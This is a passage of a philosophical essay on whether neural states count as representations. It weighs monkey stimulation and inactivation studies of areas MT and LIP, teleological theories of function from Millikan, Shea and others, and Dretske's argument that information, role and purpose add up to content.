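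The experimenters tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect on the choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often. In one example, the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another the figure was 20.1%.

The current is unlikely to have acted on the eye movements the monkeys used to answer, because the preferred directions and the positions of the lights varied from site to site. In one case, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them shifted the choices in opposite ways. The effect also became much smaller or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the view covered by the stimulated cells, although a current that simply moved the eyes should still have worked there.

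Electrical stimulation is still imprecise. Newsome and colleagues could not be sure which cells they had excited. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation in the visual cortex, Cicmil and Krug (2015) note that a current of 80 microamps made the monkeys worse at the task without biasing them in either direction, perhaps because the current spread to cells with other preferences. In their 2021 draft, Baker and colleagues raise the more general problem that most interventions can only increase or decrease the activity of a whole group of cells together, so they reveal little about what different patterns of activity within the group do.

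Stimulation shows that MT can influence the choice. To find out whether monkeys normally depend on it, Newsome and colleagues destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin. The next day, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction on the affected side of its view. It did as well as before on the other side, and could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes on the affected side. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT in one hemisphere, recovered only partly.

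Newsome and colleagues also recorded from 60 MT neurons during the task. For 76% of them, a decoder using that neuron's firing would have needed a motion signal between half and twice as strong as the monkey needed. This shows that MT contains enough information for the task. Since losing MT also impairs performance, and stimulating it changes the monkey's choices in the expected direction, there is very good evidence that MT has a role in judging these dots. These results do not show that all motion perception depends on MT, because the experimenters chose a display that would excite MT cells strongly and provide little useful signal to other cells.

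### Strong correlation, weak effect

Another area, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), seemed even more closely connected with the decision. While a monkey watches the dots, many LIP neurons gradually fire faster or slower, and their rates change more steeply when the motion is stronger. One would expect this of cells that add up evidence until there is enough for a choice. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested the idea by recording from both areas and then silencing each.

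They measured the link with the monkeys' choices by choice probability. This is the chance that, of two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, a neuron fired more on the one that ended in its preferred choice. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing does not help predict the choice once the stimulus is known. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Based on these figures alone, one would expect losing LIP to do more harm than losing MT.

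The opposite happened when Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into MT or LIP. They used electrodes beside the needle to check that the drug had worked. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus to an unaffected part of the view. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either side.

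Yet the injections into LIP did affect other behaviour. When the monkeys could look towards either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. So LIP had a role in choosing where to look, while its signals about the motion decision seemed more like the lamp on the toy detector. Katz and colleagues suggest that these signals may come from feedback from other areas or develop through long training.

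In an earlier experiment, by contrast, stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a given direction of motion. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that LIP is functional as a representation of the strength of the evidence. Katz and colleagues object that an electric current can also activate connected areas, including those that send signals to the stimulated cells, so the effect may have come from outside LIP.

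### When other areas take over

A part may have an important role even if removing it makes no difference. If one of an aircraft's two altimeters fails, the pilot can read the other. Similarly, other brain areas might take over when an experimenter silences LIP.

Katz and colleagues looked for this and found no sign that the monkeys' performance recovered during a session or from one session to the next. In six further sessions, they put both response targets on the affected side, to make it harder for LIP in the other hemisphere to compensate, and again found no clear effect on the decisions.

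Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues did find compensation in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They first mapped the part of LIP whose cells stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced a volume about one and a half times as large as in the earlier studies. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two others judged which of two targets appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before.

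The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The drug was still working, because the cells were still silent. At the end of a session, two of the monkeys could choose between treats on the left and right, and they still strongly preferred the unaffected side. So they had recovered on the task they had practised but not in general. Averaging over a whole session would have hidden much of the original effect.

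Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies silenced too few of the relevant cells. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display may have given the monkeys little reason to add up evidence over time. The first explanation is better, since Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the more usual moving dots.

Even so, these results do not show that LIP adds up the evidence. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere consistently biased choices towards one side, but its effect on sensitivity varied between monkeys. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both options, so silencing one side should mainly cause a bias. That may be right, but a bias would also appear if LIP only made targets on one side more attractive. Silencing both hemispheres at once would be a better test,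 because the two biases should then roughly cancel out, while a loss of evidence should still reduce sensitivity.

Jeurissen and colleagues draw the general lesson that "causation does not imply necessity". Cummins had made a similar point against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who held that chlorophyll's function is to enable photosynthesis because plants cannot photosynthesise without it. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, but it is not necessary for this, because the right kidney can do it alone. Cummins adds that the two hemispheres of the brain contain similar duplication. Inactivation studies test whether the rest of the system can manage without a part, but a part can contribute to a capacity even if the system would keep that capacity without it.

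A positive result can mislead as well. Jeurissen and colleagues cite evidence that silencing one area can impair a behaviour that the area does not normally produce, presumably because silencing it disturbs other areas that do. Inactivation studies can still be informative despite both problems, because experimenters can look at the earliest trials, use faster methods of silencing, and check whether stimulation has the opposite effect. MT passes most of these tests, and LIP gives mixed results.

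The form of an impairment can also help identify the role. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that corresponds to the frog's tectum and connects with LIP in both directions. Decisions became slower, especially when the motion was weak. The delay was up to about five times what slower eye movements could explain. This pattern fits a rise in the amount of evidence needed to end the decision. An analysis of the kind Cummins describes could then divide deciding into adding up evidence and stopping, and give the colliculus a role in stopping.

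### Faces, depth and the choice of task

Stimulation has also shown that face-selective cells affect judgements about faces. In an experiment that Cicmil and Krug review, monkeys had to decide whether an image showed a face. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferotemporal cortex made the monkeys more likely to choose "face", and the effect was larger at the more selective sites. It is still unclear whether the monkeys saw faces or were only more inclined to report them.

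Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of patients with epilepsy, who can say what they experience when a site is stimulated. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites either made the patients hallucinate faces or briefly stopped them from naming familiar ones. In another, stimulating the fusiform face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that the patients' brains may have differed, or that researchers do not have enough control over which cells a surface electrode affects. The first study also used 50 pulses a second, while the second used 200. So it is much easier to decode faces from the fusiform face area than to show what its activity does.

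Cells can carry the information that a task requires without detectably affecting performance. Many MT neurons also respond to depth, and some are sensitive enough to account for a monkey's performance in a fine depth task, where it has to notice small depth differences between a patch and its surroundings. But stimulating MT biased the monkeys' judgements only in a coarser task with larger differences. Stimulating another visual area, V4, did affect fine judgements. Cicmil and Krug also mention neurons that respond consistently to certain mismatched patterns in the two eyes, although these patterns produce no coherent impression of depth. An experimenter could read a depth signal from these neurons that the animal apparently does not use to see depth.

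In *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) found a similar contrast within a single task. They stimulated 102 sites in MT while three monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. In two of the monkeys, stimulation biased these judgments most at sites that did not respond selectively to depth. Stimulating sites selective for both direction and depth had little or no effect, although cells at those sites also carried information about direction.

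Cummins's definition fits these results well, because under it MT has a role only relative to the capacity a researcher wants to explain. MT has a role in judging the direction of dots and in coarse judgements of depth, but stimulation has not revealed a role for it in the fine depth task. A description of the information MT carries would not have predicted this difference.

### Measuring the information that reaches the choice

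Researchers often cannot intervene, especially in people, and have to work with recordings of the stimulus, the neural response and the behaviour. Measuring the information between each pair is not enough to show that information about the stimulus reaches the behaviour through the neural response. For example, one cell might track a target but have no effects, while another fires at random and triggers a strike. Together, the two cells carry information about both the target and the strike, but no information about the target reaches the strike, because each cell carries only one of the two kinds.

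Pohl and colleagues describe a measure that deals with this problem, called intersection information, which is the amount of information that the stimulus, the response and the behaviour share. It is zero for the two cells. For the toy detector, the state carries 0.53 bits about the target and 0.40 bits about the strike, but the intersection information is only 0.24 bits, which is all the information that the strikes carry about the target.

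Intersection information comes closer to measuring use than ordinary decoding does, but it is still a statistical measure. The lamp also has an intersection information of 0.24 bits, because it always matches the state. Holding the stimulus constant does not solve this problem. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, monkeys watched the image of a transparent rotating cylinder, which seems to switch direction although the image fits both directions equally well. Activity in MT predicted which direction they would report. The stimulus cannot explain that correlation, but an unrecorded area that influences both MT and the report could. Pohl and colleagues conclude that no observational data can rule this out.

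Recording and intervention work best together. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) measured choice probability in four macaques before and after local silencing, to separate decision signals that help cause the choice from those that do not. Two monkeys judged motion during recordings from MT, and two judged shapes during recordings from V4. The recordings were of local field potentials, the voltage changes produced by many cells near an electrode. The study found that signals in different frequency bands came from different sources, so a single figure for choice probability can combine signals with different roles.

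### Artificial networks

Researchers can read every internal state of an artificial neural network, set it to any value and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list three ways of finding out what a component does: ablation removes it, patching usually replaces its activity with activity from another run, and steering pushes its activity in a chosen direction. Unlike the monkeys, a network with fixed weights cannot relearn the task during the test, though it may still contain duplicate parts. Reading a state is no better a guide to its role in a network than in a brain. *Representation with a capital 'R'* distinguishes encoding information from using it functionally, and argues that many common methods in neuroscience and artificial intelligence are mainly about encoding. Complete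 access also doesn't settle how to divide the network into parts. Williams and colleagues note that the number of components found by one popular method depends on the researcher's settings, and they doubt that there must be a single correct division. This fits Cummins's account, on which an analysis that helps to explain one capacity may be of little use for another.

### Damage, control and the proper effects

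Explaining how a behaviour comes about, changing it, or predicting the results of an injury requires a description of functional role. Choice probability alone would have suggested that losing LIP impairs the motion task more than losing MT does, which is wrong. To predict the effects of damage, a doctor needs to know what each area normally does, what else could do the same work, and how quickly it could take over. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that this kind of compensation may be why small strokes often cause no symptoms until a patient has had several.

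None of these questions requires the word "representation" or a decision about what the firing means. All the MT results can be stated in terms of which motion excites the cells, what current the experimenters applied and where the monkey looked. In a given experiment, the cells' activity could be read as "the dots are moving left" or as "look at the left-hand light". The varied positions of the lights count against the second reading as an account of what the cells do, but the causal description is the same on either reading.

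A state's functional role does not show which of its effects are the proper ones. Cummins argues that if flying became a waste of energy for pigeons, or even a danger to the species, their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, because anatomy would still help to explain that complex capacity. Cummins judges an analysis by how much it explains, and a harmful capacity may need as much explanation as a useful one. The spread of an epileptic seizure through the brain, for instance, is complex and depends on the organisation of many simple parts. Neurons that pass the seizure on have a role relative to an analysis of it, but few people would say that passing on seizures is what those neurons are for.

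The same gap appears when the current causes a monkey to make a mistake. The dots drift right, the experimenters excite cells that respond most strongly to leftward motion, and the monkey looks left. The firing has had its usual effect on the choice, so its functional role does not show what went wrong.

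## Purpose: what a state is for

The monkey learned to look at the lights because it got drinks for correct looks. This look counts as a mistake because it gets no drink. A description of purpose includes facts like these, which set a standard for judging later cases.

Hearts are for pumping blood, not for making sounds, but philosophers disagree about what makes this true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three things that most of them want from an answer. Purposes should help to explain something. They should differ from lucky uses, such as a nose holding up glasses. A part should also be able to fail at its purpose, though Cummins rejects this requirement.

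### Effects that explain their causes

Biologists who say that a zebra's stripes are for deterring biting flies usually mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Garson asks in *Functions and Populations* how that explanation can work, since deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects do not normally explain their causes.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that Z is the purpose of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. This fits the stripes, but it also fits things that have no purpose. Shea recalls two examples from the debate. A small rock stays in place on a river bed because it holds a larger rock in place above it. A leaking gas hose keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who gets close enough to fix it.

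Selected effects accounts avoid these cases by being more specific about the "because". Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the view that a trait is for the effect that led natural selection to favour it. This solves the puzzle about zebras, since today's zebras have stripes because stripes kept flies off earlier zebras. Neither the rock nor the hose has a history of natural selection like this.

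Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition. Roughly, a thing can get a purpose in either of two ways:

- It is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, partly because of the features it shares with them, and it exists because they had that effect.
- It comes from something that has a purpose of its own, and that normally achieves this purpose by producing things like it.

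A heart gets its purpose in the first way. The second way covers new things. For example, no ancestor had quite the ability an infant gains by learning to recognise a neighbour's face, but the infant's face-learning mechanism is probably for keeping track of people, and it does this by producing such abilities. Millikan also applies the definition to words, customs and tools. She denies that it is a version of Wright's, since Wright did not intend his "because" to refer to past causes.

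If a thing's purpose depends on its history, it can have a purpose that it cannot achieve. A diseased heart is for pumping, even if it no longer can, because it descends from hearts that pumped. Resembling a working example is not enough, since a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being a defective one. Success also need not be typical. Even if most of a species' mating displays attract no mate, they are still for attracting mates if the occasional successes explain why the animals perform them. Clouds help to water plants and so have a role in the water cycle, but on Millikan's view they have no purpose.

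A common objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew about natural selection. Millikan answers that the definition describes what purposes turned out to be, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. People could recognise water before they knew that it was H₂O. Neander thinks the defence should not depend on giving up conceptual analysis, and analyses the concept that present-day biologists use. Either reply seems good enough, because Harvey could be right about the heart without knowing what made him right.

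A trait's evolutionary history can also make its purpose hard to identify. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory responds by counting only recent selection. Christie, Brusse and colleagues object that selection is often more complicated than this. For example, a trait may help its owners when it is rare and harm them when it is common, so no single effect explains why it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Okasha suggests that such processes may usually settle into a stable balance, and Garson argues that an explanation often needs to cite only a recent or partial contribution. Garson's reply is reasonable, but it means that a purpose may be only a small part of why a trait exists.

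### Keeping the system going

A second group of accounts, called organisational accounts, explains purpose by how living things maintain themselves. On these accounts, a part is for doing something if doing it helps maintain the organised system, which in turn keeps the part in existence. The heart is for pumping because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body supplies the heart's own cells with oxygen. This explanation does not rely on what the hearts of ancestors did.

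The hardest cases are parts and behaviours that benefit offspring at the expense of the animal itself. Shea takes several from Paul Griffiths. In some small Australian marsupials, the males put so much into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. Some male spiders mate even though the female will then eat them. The mating behaviour obviously has a purpose, but its purpose isn't to keep the spider alive.

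A defender of the organisational account could say that the system includes later generations. Artiga and Martínez argue that organisational accounts need to include them anyway, to explain the purpose of what parents pass on to their young. But they argue that the resulting account has the same structure as Wright's, in which a trait is there because of what it does. If so, the organisational account is no longer an alternative to the historical ones.

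Some versions instead define a trait's purpose as whatever it is likely to contribute to survival or reproduction in the future. Shea objects that almost anything might help an animal to survive in some circumstances, so without history to narrow down the candidates, there would be far too many purposes. Shea also objects that an effect that has not happened yet cannot explain why the animal behaves as it does now. The first objection applies to everyone, but the second matters only to people who want purposes to explain why things are there.

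### Reaching a goal despite disturbances

A third approach looks at the behaviour itself. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding text of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal. A goal here is a final state in which the system stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. In the cases that interest them most, the system works by negative feedback, using signals from the goal to detect how far off it still is and correct its course.

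A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, although someone made it for a purpose, because its movement has no final state to reach. A gun is not either, since a person can fire it at random. Feedback can also go wrong if a machine overcorrects each time it strays from its line, making it swing further and further from side to side. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

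Something can have a purpose without using feedback during its movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves point out that a frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the strike once it has begun. They call the strike purposeful but not "teleological", which they reserve for behaviour controlled by feedback. The toy detector's strike is of the same kind.

In lectures published in 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems more generally, as those that reach the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. He was aware that this classification might depend on the observer. Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel's remark that it is an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis, since people once thought falling bodies and rising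 smoke were directed at goals. Nagel still considered this approach the most reasonable.

The view that a system's goal is whatever it reaches in spite of disturbances has most difficulty with a system that persistently does the wrong thing. Shea imagines a guided missile that misjudges its own position and so always lands a kilometre north of its target, whatever the wind. On this view, the missile's goal is the empty ground where it lands, so it succeeds every time.

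Millikan makes a related objection. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not under water, at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit or just after swallowing cyanide, so to say what a mouse tends to do, we have to say under which conditions. Millikan concludes that these are the conditions in which the behaviour helped earlier mice to survive, which means the explanation again depends on history. We can't use the conditions in which the mouse's escape mechanism works properly, because that assumes we already know what the mechanism is for. We can't use the conditions mice are usually in either, since throwing every other mouse into outer space would not change what this one's legs are for.

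### Task functions

Shea combines persistence with history. An outcome is what Shea calls a "task function" of a system if it meets two conditions:

- It is robust: the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different relevant circumstances.
- Either someone designed the system to produce it, or producing it in the past has systematically helped to stabilise it. It can do this by contributing directly to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the system's learning to produce it, or, in the case of an organism, to its survival.

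The mountain chickadee, a small North American bird, meets both conditions in every way except design. Starting from many different places, it can find food it has hidden in many kinds of spot. Finding food has kept the individual bird alive and taught it to come back, and natural selection has presumably favoured chickadees that could find their hidden food.

The definition rules out several unwanted cases. A ball that shakes constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from any side, but it does not respond to inputs, so the outcome is not robust in the required sense. A detector that comes on at both 20°C and 19.5°C has responded to only one kind of input. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it goes on reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. An accident that benefits an animal does not create a task function.

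The three kinds of history can conflict. A rat will learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, so the stimulation becomes a task function, although it helps the rat neither survive nor reproduce. Shea accepts this, and similarly holds that a male spider approaches the female for reproduction, because doing so helped its ancestors reproduce, while other behaviour of the same spider is for staying alive.

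Shea uses task functions to pick out the systems whose behaviour is worth explaining by representations, which is why he requires robustness. He does not offer them as a general account of purpose, and they would be too narrow for one. Task functions belong to the outputs of whole systems, not to parts such as hearts. If the toy detector responds to only one kind of cue, catching targets is not one of its task functions, even if an engineer built it to catch them. For the question of what something is for, the second condition is the important part, and the history it refers to can be as recent as last week's learning.

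### Swampman

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact duplicate of a living person. Philosophers call the duplicate Swampman. It walks, eats and seems to talk sensibly, but it has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On any historical account of purpose, its heart is not yet for pumping and its eyes are not yet for seeing.

Millikan accepts this, and compares the many people who would say that the duplicate's heart had a purpose to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. In the real world, nothing nearly so complex has arisen without the right kind of history, so a thing's present abilities are excellent evidence that it has a purpose. But those abilities don't give it that purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is evidence that a liquid is acidic but isn't what makes it acidic.

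Millikan makes a comparison, while Shea gives an argument about two imaginary simple systems assembled by lightning. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand, and it corrects its reach just as skilfully whenever an object changes course. If persistence were enough to give a system a purpose, every miss would be a success for Misser and an occasional catch would be a failure. If a small accident then made Catcher exactly like Misser, nothing about its present condition would determine whether it was failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. But if Catcher had already been catching things for a while, and the catches had helped to train it or keep it going, the accident would have made it fail.

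On Shea's view, Swampman lacks purposes only briefly. After a few meals, getting food is a task function of its behaviour, because earlier meals have kept it alive. On accounts that recognise only evolutionary history, a duplicate could live and learn for fifty years without acquiring any purposes, which is a much more awkward result. Shea limits the claim to simple systems and leaves open the possibility that a conscious duplicate has real thoughts from the start.

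Shea claims that in simple systems only history could make one outcome a success and another a failure, but accounts that explain purpose by survival can also draw this distinction. If Swampman is disposed to pick and eat a poisonous berry, they can call this a failure because the berry will kill it. And if Swampman's heart stopped in its first minute, a doctor would try to restart it without asking where Swampman came from. Shea would answer that accounts based on future survival allow too many purposes. That is a fair objection, but Shea's claim about success and failure then depends on it. Historical accounts still look better for explaining why things are there, but they are less convincing when they make history the *only* source of the difference between a heart that works and one that does not.

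### Broken, unsuccessful or false

However we explain purpose, it sets a standard for success without supplying content. A heart is supposed to pump and may fail to, but it is not about anything, so a heartbeat has no accuracy conditions. Even an elaborate biological process can have a purpose without content. Animals have several backup mechanisms that make sure an embryo develops all the features of one sex together. Shea cites this as an outcome that is robust and has an evolutionary history but involves no representations.

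Millikan calls "defective" a normative notion. Shea thinks the standard for counting something as defective is only a fact about the system and its history. Similarly, whether a friend waves when we meet is just a fact, although we may then blame the friend for not waving. This disagreement matters little for describing states, because Millikan and Shea agree about which hearts are defective.

Three different things can go wrong with a system that has a purpose:

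- Part of it may be broken. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood.
- Every part may work, and the system may still not achieve its goal. One way for a plant to get a seed into a sunny gap in a forest is to scatter seeds in all directions. Most of them land in the shade, although nothing is wrong with the plant.
- One of its states may be false.

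The heart and the plant show that the first two can happen where nothing is false. They can also happen without error in a system that has representations. Someone reaching for a cup may know exactly where it is and miss because their arm cramps or because somebody else picks it up first. Error can also occur without the first two. A person with no broken part may misjudge where the cup is but still get it because someone knocks the table and the cup slides under their hand.

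A false state is therefore different from a state that fails its purpose, and Christopher Peacocke has argued that a state could always be false and still serve its purpose. Suppose that an animal always represents a predator 30 feet away as being only 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and is more likely to survive because of it. Evolution would then have favoured the error. Shea replies that if the state only makes the animal run, there is no reason to say that it represents 20 feet. If the animal's speed suits predators at 30 feet, that would suggest that the state correctly represents 30 feet. The state could be wrong about the distance only if something else fixed what it represented, for example if the animal also used it to aim stones and threw them 20 feet. This is a good reply for simple systems. It also shows how little a purpose determines by itself, because when a state guides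 only one kind of behaviour, there is no basis for saying that it represents the wrong distance.

### A detector whose alarms are mostly false

A state can serve its purpose even if what people would naturally take it to mean is usually untrue. Suppose that an engineer builds the toy detector to catch targets, and that it now strikes whenever its state is on and never when it is off. Every strike at a real target succeeds. A catch is worth 10, and a vain strike costs 1. If the chance that a target is present is p, the average payoff of a strike is

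10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1

This is greater than zero if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. So striking can be worthwhile even when there is probably nothing there.

Let targets be present on 2% of occasions. The state is still on for 90% of targets and for 10% of non-targets, so

p(target | on) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A target is present on 20 of 1,000 occasions. The device's state is on for 18 of those 20 and for 98 of the other 980. The table compares the device with two simple rules and with a more cautious detector, whose state is on for 30% of targets and 0.5% of non-targets.

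| | Catches | Vain strikes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike when the state is on | 18 | 98 | 82 |
| Never strike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always strike | 20 | 980 | −780 |
| Strike when the cautious detector is on | 6 | about 5 | about 55 |

The original device does best, although 98 of its 116 strikes catch nothing. The cautious detector is right more than half the time when it is on, but it misses too many targets. A state that was never on would be useless, yet it would match the presence or absence of a target on 980 occasions, compared with 900 for the original device.

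The result also depends on the surroundings. If targets are present on only 1% of occasions, the device makes 9 catches and 99 vain strikes in 1,000 occasions, for a total payoff of −9. The device is unchanged and no part of it is broken. It is still for catching targets, but never striking would give a higher payoff. The device breaks even when targets are present on slightly less than 1.1% of occasions.

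None of this decides whether the 98 vain strikes involve a false state. The state is false each time if "on" means "there is a target", but true each time if it means "there is a good enough chance of a target to be worth a strike", and the payoffs are the same on both readings. Shea accepts the first kind of description in some cases, and says that an animal may often misrepresent its surroundings while working just as evolution designed it to. Baker and colleagues discuss a real case with similar payoffs, in which many animals take evasive action when a dark shape looms up, because failing to flee from a predator is far worse than fleeing from nothing. The relevant cells may track looming patterns of light very reliably, but the patterns themselves are not dangerous, and researchers generally assume that the animal represents something worth avoiding. This difference in consequences helps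 to explain why the animal flees so readily, but a further theory, such as teleosemantics, is needed to infer what its state means.

### Finding out what something is for

A claim about a state's purpose needs evidence that the state has a useful effect now and that this effect helps to explain why the state is there. For zebra stripes, the effect is the easier part to show. Tsetse flies seem to avoid landing on striped surfaces, and researchers can test this with any striped surface. Concluding that stripes spread or persisted among zebras because they deter flies requires a further inference, which researchers must weigh against other possible explanations.

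There is much less evidence for extinct animals. Biologists still debate whether the early feathers of some dinosaurs were for display or for keeping warm. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argue that palaeontologists usually can't find out what selection favoured in extinct animals, and so must study what the fossil structures could do. Biologists often have good indirect evidence for historical claims about purpose, so other critics seem to exaggerate when they say that such claims are untestable in general. An organ as intricate and well suited to one task as the eye is very unlikely to have arisen without selection for that task. This argument works less well for a small group of nerve cells, whose activity may be a side effect of something else that was useful.

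Learned purposes are easier to study because an experimenter can observe the learning as it happens. In some experiments, people learn to press one key for one picture and another key for a different one, and earn points for correct answers. The experimenter knows what each press has earned, and can change the rewards to see whether the presses change too. The monkeys in the motion experiments had a similar history, so there is evidence that the purpose of their looks at the lights was to get drinks.

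Another test is to disturb a system and see what it restores. Shea describes people who put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. At first they miss a target by nearly that much. With practice they can touch it again, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the opposite direction until they readjust. Their arm movements have changed but the outcome is the same, which is good evidence that learning maintains the ability to touch the target, not any particular movement. Some patients with cerebellar damage can correct a reach while it is under way but do not adapt to the goggles. So evidence that a system keeps to a goal from moment to moment is not evidence that it can learn from its failures.

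### Why it is there and how it works

We need to describe a state's purpose to explain why the state exists, or why the animal still behaves as it does, and to determine which of the state's effects count as success.

Press (2008), in *The scientific use of "representation" and "function"*, warns that nearly all philosophers' definitions of these words make the scientific explanations that use them empty. Explanations that appeal to purpose carry the same risk. If "stripes are for deterring flies" just means that zebras have stripes because stripes deterred flies, then adding that zebras have stripes *because* of what stripes are for explains nothing further. But the first statement is already the explanation, and it isn't empty, because it could turn out to be false.

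How a mechanism works now is a separate question from what it is for. Two hearts with the same structure in the same conditions will pump in the same way, even if one belongs to Swampman, because a heart's past can affect what it does now only through its present condition. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, agrees that purposes of this kind do not cause anything in the mechanism, but argues that they still have an important place in physiologists' explanations of how bodies and brains operate. One reason may be that physiologists usually describe how a healthy heart works, and they need some way to decide which hearts are healthy. But once they have chosen a heart to study, they can explain each beat without mentioning what the heart is for.

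The same is true of repairs. An engineer could trace all 98 of the toy detector's vain strikes through its wiring without knowing why anyone built it. But to decide whether the detector needs adjusting, the engineer would have to know that it is for catching targets and how much a catch is worth.

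## Whether the three together amount to representation

Teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by purpose, is meant to settle questions such as whether the toy detector's state is false on its 98 unsuccessful strikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives it one content instead of another. Supporters of teleosemantics have argued mostly about particular contents, while many critics doubt that the theories describe representations at all.

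### Dretske's argument

The best-known argument that information, functional role and purpose add up to representation comes from Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, quotes a later example of Dretske's about an animal called Buster, which can see a dangerous kind of thing, O, and quickly learns to avoid it. Applied to Buster, the argument runs as follows:

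1. Buster has an internal state, C, that indicates that an O is nearby.
2. Buster's learning makes C a cause of avoidance, and it does so because C indicates Os.
3. A state that came to control behaviour because it indicates something thereby has the purpose of indicating it.
4. A thing can fail at its purpose, so C may sometimes occur when there is no O.
5. C therefore represents that an O is nearby, and misrepresents when there isn't one.

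Indicating is carrying information in Dretske's strict sense, so nothing can indicate an O that is not there. But a state whose purpose is to indicate Os can fail to do so. Dretske considers this possibility of failure essential. In a passage Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, Dretske says that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has something close to meaning when it gets things right.

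Dretske also wants the content to explain behaviour. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater, but it turns on the heater and not the washing machine because someone wired it that way. Similarly, an O triggers Buster's avoidance, but what C indicated during learning explains why C causes avoidance and not feeding. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that C acquires its purpose only by coming to cause avoidance, so that purpose can't explain why C causes it. C's past record of indicating Os explains that. This is a good objection to Dretske's account of explanation, but C could have content even if the content didn't explain behaviour in this way.

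The strict definition causes more trouble for the argument itself, because an unreliable state like the toy detector's never indicates a target. Facchin writes in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that Dretske later required only that a state make something more likely. The toy detector's state meets this weaker requirement, but it raises the chance of a target just as much on a false alarm as on a hit. If the state's purpose is only to raise that chance, it achieves its purpose on all 98 false alarms, so step 4 no longer yields any errors.

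Dretske could keep the strict definition and say that C indicated Os perfectly while Buster was learning. But if a harmless lookalike set off C even once during that time, then C indicated only that there was an O *or* a lookalike, and later lookalikes would not make C false. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees a persistent tension in theories that derive content from an animal's past, between giving states definite contents and allowing them to be wrong.

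Dretske worried about how far out into the world a content reaches. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate the absence of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. Natural selection favoured the magnets for indicating the absence of oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

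In 1986 Dretske answered that definite content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If there is no limit to the cues an animal can learn to use, its state can't represent just a fixed list of cues. This requirement would deny definite content to innate senses, which is a serious drawback. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement, though he still held that only learning produces the kind of content that explains behaviour.

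### Starting from the user or from the stimulus

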